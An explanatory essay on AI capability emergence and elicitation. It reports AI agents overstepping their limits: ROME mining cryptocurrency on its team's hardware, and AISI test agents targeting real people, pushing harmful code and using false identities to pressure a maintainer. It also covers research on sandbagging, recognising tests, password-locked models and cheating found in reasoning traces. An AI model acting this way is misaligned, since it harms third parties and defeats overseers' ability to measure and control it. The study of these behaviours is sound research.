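In another case the model did more of the work alone. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which Carter Leffer asked Astra to try the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Astra chose the message that looked most promising and guessed that it contained a place name, ROSENOW, twice in a row. Codebreakers call such a guess a crib and use it to rule out machine settings that could not have turned the guessed text into the coded message. Astra then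 wrote simulators of Enigma and of the Bombe, the wartime machine that searched for settings, and ran the search until it found the key.

A solution to a long enciphered message can usually be checked against the message itself, because a wrong key gives nonsense. A short message may have several sensible readings. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed how to estimate the length at which only one remains. His method divides the bits needed to specify the key by the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. For a cipher that swaps each letter of the English alphabet for another, this is about 88 / 3.2, or 28 letters. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, relayed a report that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and a reader replied with a link to a claimed refutation. That cipher is only two lines of numbers,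 so even a plausible reading could be wrong.

Schneier attributes such successes to AI being good at problems that take a lot of searching and testing. The historian Benjamin Breen lists similar conditions in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026). He looks for problems with digitised data that a model can work on by writing its own code, and above all for solutions that someone can clearly prove or disprove. Reinforcement learning on programming also depends on answers that a computer can check, so developers had deliberately trained most parts of this skill.

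There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic trained models on unsolved historical ciphers, but simple ciphers are a common programming exercise, and the training data must have included many. Users discovered the skill by asking models to solve ciphers, much as AI Dungeon players discovered what GPT-3 could discuss. The rush of solutions therefore doesn't show exactly when models gained the skill. A few public successes lead many more people to try, and an earlier model might have solved the easier ciphers if anyone had asked.

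### The ROME agent

Developers can also discover unrequested behaviour before anyone uses the model. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained an open language model, Qwen3, first on over a million recorded runs of multi-step work, mostly programming, and then with reinforcement learning. ROME solved 57.4% of the real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a good result for a model of its size.

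During training, a cloud firewall reported security policy violations by the team's servers. The team first suspected a break-in or a faulty setting, but the alerts kept recurring at times that matched episodes in which the agent was running code. Among other things, the agent had diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency, which was not part of any of its tasks.

The mining was probably unintended, since the team had no apparent reason to train a model to waste the team's hardware and first treated the alerts as an attack by someone else. However, the evidence is the developers' own account of logs that outsiders can't inspect. It is less clear that the episode revealed a new capability. Starting a mining program takes a few commands, and instructions are easy to find online. An agent trained to install and run software could almost certainly have done it on request.

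The team describes the agent's unrequested actions, including mining cryptocurrency, as side effects of letting an agent use tools freely under reinforcement learning. This is plausible for actions that help to finish a task, such as looking for other machines to use. It explains mining less well, because the coins would not have raised the agent's score. If mining became more common as training went on, training was probably rewarding it indirectly. If it stayed rare and scattered, the agent may have been repeating things from its training text.

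### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

Security monitoring also uncovered a more serious case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

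Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-scope actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. Agents in some later runs found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so these figures are not clean rates.

Some of the actions resulted from misidentifying targets. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. AISI can't yet tell when or to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

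Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* gives two interpretations of the incident. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of *Large Language Models and Emergence*, sees it as a case of the old problem of systems finding shortcuts their designers didn't intend, such as box riding. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. In her view, saying that an AI went rogue hides the decisions of the people who gave it the tools and the access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. He thinks similar behaviour at several developers suggests the problem is hard to fix, since the companies have strong financial reasons to get rid of it.

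Mitchell is right that the set-up made unsanctioned actions more likely. AISI never told the agents to leave real people alone, and faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. But the set-up can't be the whole explanation. In some of the runs with unsanctioned actions, the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended. All seven models were also asked to hack, and 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds. Something about the models themselves must explain why they behaved differently from one another.

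AISI described the behaviour as new and more severe than it had anticipated. Language models could write persuasive messages and invent identities long before 2026, but AISI had not previously observed an agent using these skills on real people without being told to. This is a matter of propensity, though greater capability also contributed, because a weaker agent would have lost track of such a long effort.

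Later tests by Anthropic also suggest that harmful behaviour is not simply a by-product of skill. After investigating four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, even though it does at least as well on Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

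Anthropic also found that the incidents were severe examples of failings it already knew about, mainly recklessness and biased reasoning about whether a target was real. It had not foreseen the incidents from its pre-release tests because no test had combined mixed evidence about what was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

### How the cases differ

In hide-and-seek, the agents learned their skills from scratch and had to keep improving because their opponents did. The general models of 2026 mostly combined skills that their developers had trained on purpose, such as programming and reading images, and people were surprised by how much those skills let the models do. ROME and Mythos 5 surprised their operators by doing things nobody had asked for, most of which they could have done on request.

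A forecaster would therefore have needed different information in each case. Someone who knew the simulator's physics well could have predicted that an agent could ride a box. For robots and ciphers, trying the models on many more kinds of work before release would have helped most. To predict ROME or the AISI incident, a forecaster would have had to go beyond tests of skill and estimate how often an agent takes a forbidden route when it is stuck, has open internet access and isn't sure whether its surroundings are real.

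## Why a skill can seem to appear suddenly

Several of the skills described so far seemed to appear suddenly. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between one model size and the next, and Mythos Preview took full control of a program ten times in a test where older models never had. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many such jumps come from how researchers score the tests. On this view, the models improve steadily, but all-or-nothing scoring hides most of the improvement until late.

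### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose the right answer to a question is L tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
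| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 makes two fewer errors per answer, and its exact-match score rises by about 3 percentage points. Improving from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two errors per answer, but it raises the score by 32 points. Someone tracking only the exact-match score would see almost no change, then a large jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws by supposing that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters. If p is the chance of getting a token right, the loss is −ln(p), so the chance of a perfect answer of L tokens is exp(−L × loss). The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls gradually as the model grows. They acknowledge that tokens aren't really independent, and they use the power law only as an illustration, since the argument holds as long as p rises steadily.

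Sudden jumps on multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because each answer is a single token. A model scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. If there are four options and the three wrong ones are equally likely, raising the probability of the correct one from 24% to 26% moves the score from 0 to 1, although the model has barely changed.

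Small tests make jumps look even sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), so on most graphs it looks the same as a model that can't do the task at all. A tester would need roughly 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### Testing the explanation

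Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Under exact-match scoring, the jump appeared when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

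Four models are not many for judging the shape of a curve, especially when the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. The formula also limits how much of the gap in scores the scoring method can explain, because a sum of two three-digit numbers has only three or four digits. If the sum had three digits and a model got each one right independently, an 8% score would imply 43% accuracy per digit, and an 80% score would imply 93%. Exact-match scoring exaggerates the gap between those two GPT-3 models, but the larger one was still far better at each digit.

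In a second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps in scores across BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They divided the total change in a score by the typical change from one model size to the next, so a high value means that most of the change came in one step. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five ever showed a jump. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the entries. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric, because a metric that most tasks use will also account for most of the jumps. As a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which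 measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. In small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they measured the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the skill seemed to appear abruptly. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters but seemed to jump when they had to get several right in a row.

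These experiments prove that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced every reported jump. The paper states that large language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

### When only the whole task counts

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often the right metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23, he writes, wants 38 and has little use for 37, even though it is close. If a model goes from almost never giving the right answer to usually giving it, its usefulness has jumped, even if its errors declined gradually.

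This reply carries more weight for agents, because their tasks can have hundreds of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same formula to steps instead of tokens. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, the length of task it can finish with probability s is about

ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 69-step tasks half the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 693-step tasks just as often. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which a test of single steps might miss, therefore lets the agent do tasks ten times as long. This fits the results of AISI's simulated network attack, where Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by much more in attacks finished than in steps completed.

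The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout a task, and experiments contradict this. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had less than an even chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. When the experimenters planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect.

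The chance of success per step, p, may not stay constant during a real task. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. If so, the tasks it can finish 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it can finish half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual data can't establish this, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. In four experiments with two open models, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. The length of a task can therefore change p. The formula p^L explains why success on long tasks can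 rise steeply, but it is a poor way to calculate when that will happen.

### Whether a smoother metric gives a forecast

Finding a smooth metric after a jump is much easier than using one to predict the jump. Wei grants that a gradually improving measure would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but at the time of writing had seen no substantial evidence that any could. In the 2022 data, cross-entropy loss on the correct answers improved even in small models that scored no better than chance. The small models were therefore learning something, but the improvement in loss didn't let anyone predict when the scores would rise.

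In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, makes the related objection that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. In 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* still started from the premise that researchers could predict loss well but specific capabilities much less reliably.

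Boaz Barak explains part of the difficulty in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023). As an athlete trains, the height of their jump increases gradually, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures jump height can predict the success. Many reasoning tasks, however, require several parts to go right together, and people may not know what those parts are until something has solved the task. Addition obviously breaks down into digits, but before models could write browser exploits, nobody had a similar list of parts for that task with a measured success rate for each.

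### Jumps that persist under smooth metrics

Some jumps remain after researchers change the metric. Wei points to the task of transcribing text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the cross-entropy loss curve itself bends sharply at a certain model size. On some other tasks, several metrics that give partial credit all rise at the same threshold. On still other tasks, scores get worse over several model sizes before they rise sharply. Steady improvement in p can't produce that initial decline, because p^L rises whenever p does.

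The most systematic evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, so a small model trained on more text could match a larger one trained on less.

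On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were two sets of school and professional exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. On these, the models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

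When the two exam sets were also scored with smooth metrics, the probability that the models gave to the correct option started to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score started improving earlier, but this was misleading, because a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. On a four-option question, a model that picks an option at random and gives it 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. This weakens the LaMDA test, since a steadily improving Brier score is not enough to show that a skill is improving steadily.

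Scores climb gradually once loss has passed the threshold, which is a less abrupt change than the word "emergent" suggests. Du and colleagues also didn't try smooth metrics on the word problems, which require an exact answer and where p^L could explain the flat start. Their figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so another developer couldn't reuse it.

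Even so, knowing the threshold would help with forecasting. A scaling law predicts how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, so a developer who knew the threshold could estimate how much compute it would take for the skill to begin improving. But developers can't locate the threshold from the scores of models whose loss is still above it, because those scores all look like guessing.

### The role of chance in training

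Much of this argument relied on the assumption that a model of a given size and training either has a skill or lacks it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training the same kind of network many times, each with a different random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. Researchers who draw scaling curves usually train one model at each size, so they can't see how much the result depends on the seed.

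Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks at each size. At many sizes, some networks did well on the longer numbers and the rest mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful ones. But the most common score jumped from low to high when successes began to outnumber failures.

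Random variation between training runs can make a single series of models appear to jump. If 10% of runs succeed at the smallest size, 50% at a middle size and 90% at the largest, a researcher who trains one model at each size will most likely record a failure at the smallest and a success at the largest, with a sudden change somewhere between. Zhao and colleagues trained models on a counting task, using 250 random seeds per size. With the same data and settings, scores jumped with size for one seed and rose almost in a straight line for another.

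A real threshold did exist, but at a much smaller size than a single series would suggest. For addition, highly successful runs first appeared in networks with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, but became typical only in larger ones. A skill can therefore be possible at a size where most attempts to train it fail. In the counting task, single-layer networks always failed on longer sequences, however wide they were.

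Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, a measure that changes continuously, and the results still formed two groups, so the grouping is not caused by exact-match scoring.

To study a real language model without training it from scratch 80 times, researchers took Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to 80 different sets of random values. They trained each resulting model further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored near zero. At 10%, one group scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the models scored around 25% or higher. A model three times as large reached that level with only 10%. Loss on the MMLU questions also split into clusters across the models,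 while the distribution of overall training loss had a single smooth peak.

The language-model evidence is weaker than the arithmetic evidence because the main difference between the two groups was whether a model could answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much simpler skill than knowing the answers. And resetting two parts of a trained model is only a rough substitute for training a new one.

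Another experiment trained small networks from scratch on an English grammar task. Turning "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question requires moving the main auxiliary verb ("does") to the front, not the first one ("doesn't"). The questions in the training data fitted both this rule and the wrong rule of moving the first auxiliary. On sentences that distinguish the rules, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither consistently. Six-layer networks were more consistent. Most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

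If large models behave this way, a forecaster needs to estimate both the probability that a training run will produce a skill and how good the model will be at it if it does. A few successes among many small runs would be an early warning that a forecaster could miss by fitting a curve to one run at each model size. Developers can afford to train a small model many times, but can rarely afford to train their largest more than once.

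### Sudden learning within a training run

Researchers can also save copies of a single network throughout its training and look for the point where it acquires a skill. Several such studies have found sudden changes, many involving attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights determine which tokens influence the next prediction. One well-known kind, the induction head, finds the previous occurrence of the current token and gives a high weight to the token that followed it, so the model can continue a sequence that has started to repeat.

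*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Using the earlier text improved the models' predictions by less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) before the change and by about 0.4 nats afterwards. The change coincided with the formation of induction heads.

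*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks skills of this kind in Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved at many points in training. The study covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. These copies were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

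The formula p^L can't explain these jumps, because the answer is one token and Baherwani and colleagues measured its probability directly. They also found evidence of the cause by taking the copy of the model from just before the jump and replacing the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the copy just after. This change alone let the earlier copy do most of what the later one could. The earlier copy had apparently already learned the rest of what it needed, and lacked only attention to the right parts of the input.

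Experiments on artificial data support this explanation. A small transformer had to predict 16 bits, each of which depended on three of 16 earlier bits. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped when the network found which earlier bits mattered for one of its outputs. When Baherwani and colleagues guided the attention heads towards the right bits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. In another artificial task, lengthening the input alone made learning abrupt instead of gradual, and lengthening it further prevented any progress within 10,000 steps.

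All these models are tiny by current standards and the skills are elementary, so it is unknown whether a large model learns to write exploits or control robots in the same way. A complex skill may depend on many small ones learned at different times, so it could improve gradually even if each part arrived suddenly. Averaging over many skills also explains how sudden learning can coexist with smooth scaling laws. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that models go through many breakthroughs that disappear when researchers average all the data into one loss curve. The curve looks smoother when the breakthroughs are spread more widely over training.

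Some claims of a sudden transition are less convincing than others. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in an S-shaped curve, without a matching change in the loss. They regard this as a genuine reorganisation of the model because their statistics are continuous. But those statistics depend on counting a word as correct only if every letter is right, so the p^L effect could produce much of this curve.

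### Smooth, sudden and predictable

The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The dispute has lasted partly because people use "emergence" for several properties that can occur separately. A skill improves smoothly if some measure of it changes gradually, and appears suddenly if a score that people care about changes abruptly. Both are true of addition in GPT-3. Whether anyone could have predicted the change is a separate question.

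Even a measure that improves smoothly can give a poor forecast of success on a long task. Suppose a developer expects an agent's next version to get 98% of steps right, give or take one percentage point. If a task has 100 steps and the agent can't correct mistakes, multiplying the chances of success at each step gives an overall success rate of 5% at 97% accuracy, 13% at 98% and 37% at 99%. So even with a precise forecast for each step, the developer can't tell whether the agent will finish the task about one time in 20 or more than one time in three.

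A sudden change can still be predictable. Once Du and colleagues knew the loss at which their models started to improve on exam questions, they could have predicted fairly well when another model trained on the same text would start to improve. When a skill's appearance depends on the random seed, even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability, and a developer who trains one large model sees only one outcome.

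## Finding hidden ability and tracing its cause

Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill, so a test score is only a lower bound on its ability. Researchers call the work of raising this bound elicitation.

A test for hidden ability has to limit how much help the model gets. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. A tester may ask a model to translate French like a professional, but may not paste a French dictionary into the prompt. If a reasonable prompt exists but the tester doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that tester.

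### How testers raise the bound

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how well a model performs. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The scaffold also matters. One of Mythos Preview's competitors managed to run code of its choice on ExploitBench only with its own scaffold. The number of steps a model is allowed matters too, as GPT-6 Astra's gains on RoboDojo showed.

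*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures the effect of extra attempts. The experimenters took 29 school maths problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem. The model's average chance of solving a problem was 23.5% with one attempt, 60% with four, 91% with 16 and 100% with 64. If every problem had had the same 23.5% chance, 16 attempts would have given 99% instead of 91%, so some problems must have been much harder for the model than others. Because difficulty varies in this way, a forecast from the average success rate will usually overstate how much extra attempts help.

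### Password-locked models

A tester can also look for hidden ability by fine-tuning a model on examples of the task. How well this works on ordinary models is hard to judge, because nobody knows how much ability stayed hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding skills in models on purpose.

For programming, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion parameters. They then tried to recover the full skill without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with the password. They repeated this for competition maths, MMLU questions and explaining mistakes in code.

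On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have revealed a skill the model already had. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one area of maths unlocked the other areas, and unlocking one skill sometimes unlocked another that had a different password.

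The method did worse when the demonstrations were poor. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, brought the locked model above Llama's level but often left it far below its own full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills using demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have missed some ability. The problem gets harder as models improve, because testers may not find a person or another model that can demonstrate a skill at the tested model's full level.

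A tester who has no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This recovered most of the programming skill but did much worse on maths. There, the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem correctly, so the training had almost no correct answers to reward.

Skills that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to be good at most of the tasks, which probably made the hidden skills easier to recover. In a small experiment, models that had learned the lock from scratch needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it by fine-tuning, though the amounts were still small. The experiments therefore support fine-tuning as a good way to find a skill that the tester already suspects and can demonstrate, but they are much weaker evidence about skills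 nobody has thought to look for.

### Holding back and recognising tests

Password-locked models underperform because researchers trained them to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research looked for the same behaviour in models without such training. It gave models an arithmetic test and a document warning that a high score would lead the developers to remove the skill. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then got more questions wrong. Because the document strongly suggested a motive, the experiment shows that these models could underperform on purpose, but not how often they would in an ordinary test.

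To underperform only on tests, a model must also be able to recognise them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, meaning there was an 83% chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

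Testers can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used another AI to read GPT-5's reasoning in this way. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also revealed many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI fill in a checklist to confirm that nothing about the model or its training made the results misleading. Checking a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down the reasoning that drives its answers, and will miss underperformance that the model doesn't need to plan in writing.

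Reinforcement learning relies more on the model's cooperation than fine-tuning on demonstrations does, because it can only reward good attempts that the model makes. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test models that resist training, so their results may be too optimistic for such models.

### Memorised answers

When testers find a skill, they first have to rule out that the model remembered the answers. They can then try to trace the skill to a cause by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

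Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorized its arithmetic answers by searching the training text for the problems in their test. They found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain a score of 80%. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, as a person might when working out a sum. Outsiders can rarely run such a search now because companies don't publish their training text. Searching for exact matches also misses reworded problems.

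The alternative is to test on tasks that are newer than the training data. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 by writing about a thousand school maths problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones did about as well on both. The new tasks have to be as hard as the old ones, or harder questions could be the reason for a lower score. SCONE-bench's 12 recent attacks on smart contracts are new enough, but with so few it is hard to match the difficulty of older attacks.

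Unsolved problems are better still, because there is no answer to remember. When Astra found the key to an unbroken Enigma message, it can't have copied the solution. But it almost certainly learned the method from its training text, since people have written a great deal about how the Bombe worked. These checks can show whether an agent recalled an answer or worked it out, but not where it got the ability to work it out.

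### Model, scaffold and run-time compute

To measure what a scaffold contributes, a tester can run the same model in several scaffolds. This gets expensive, as a single run of an agent on SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, instead estimate the contributions from public results, in which many models appear with more than one scaffold. They give each model, scaffold and task its own number, and predict that an agent succeeds at a task with probability

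σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the standard formula for capability, the two θs are abilities, and β is the task's difficulty. A scaffold that is better by one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 for any model. This would raise a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 1% chance to only 2.7%, so the same scaffold can look very valuable on one test and nearly useless on another.

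Ge and colleagues tested the formula on pairings of model and scaffold that it had not been fitted to, although each model and each scaffold had appeared in other pairings. The AUC, here the chance that a random success gets a higher predicted probability than a random failure, was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. Much of this accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, since a prediction based only on each task's average success rate scored 0.852 and 0.839. A version fitted to all the data, including the results it was supposed to predict, reached only 0.949 and 0.935, so a formula of this type could do little better.

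Predictions for a whole new benchmark were much worse. The best AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, a set of tasks about making programs faster. In this setting the formula also had to estimate each task's difficulty from its description, tests and solution, with no data from agents' attempts at it.

The formula can rank scaffolds, but it can't be used to work out what share of an agent's success comes from the scaffold, because adding one to every model's ability and subtracting one from every scaffold's would leave all the predictions the same. It also assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally, and Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as companies train models together with their own scaffolds. This assumption is a serious limitation for unintended capabilities, because the formula leaves out skills that appear only when a particular model gets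 a particular tool, such as a debugger.

Run-time compute is the easiest cause to isolate, because a tester can keep the model and scaffold fixed and change only the number of tokens, steps or attempts, as in the RoboDojo comparison. Isolating it from the history of released models is much harder. Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, but in the same few months developers began to use both more run-time compute and more reinforcement learning. One of the four metrics it examined, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, did not accelerate. WeirdML V2 allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work, which would explain the exception, but the tight run-time limits might also explain it.

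### Does reinforcement learning create skills?

Researchers separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning by comparing a base model, which has only had pretraining, with the same model after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), giving the models many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when limited to one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce.

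Soon afterwards, Nvidia researchers reported the opposite in *ProRL*. After much longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the base model had failed at no matter how many attempts it got.

Both results can be right, as a small calculation with pass@k shows. Suppose that reinforcement learning changes a model's chance of solving three problems as follows:

| Problem | Chance per attempt, before | Chance per attempt, after | pass@256, before | pass@256, after |
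|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| B | 2% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| C | 0.001% | 20% | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

On a test split equally between problems like A and B, the trained model solves 45% on a single attempt, compared with 3.5% for the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly 100% and the trained model 50%, because training has made the trained model stop using an approach that occasionally worked on B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern. On a test of problems like C, the trained model is far ahead at both one attempt and 256, as in *ProRL*.

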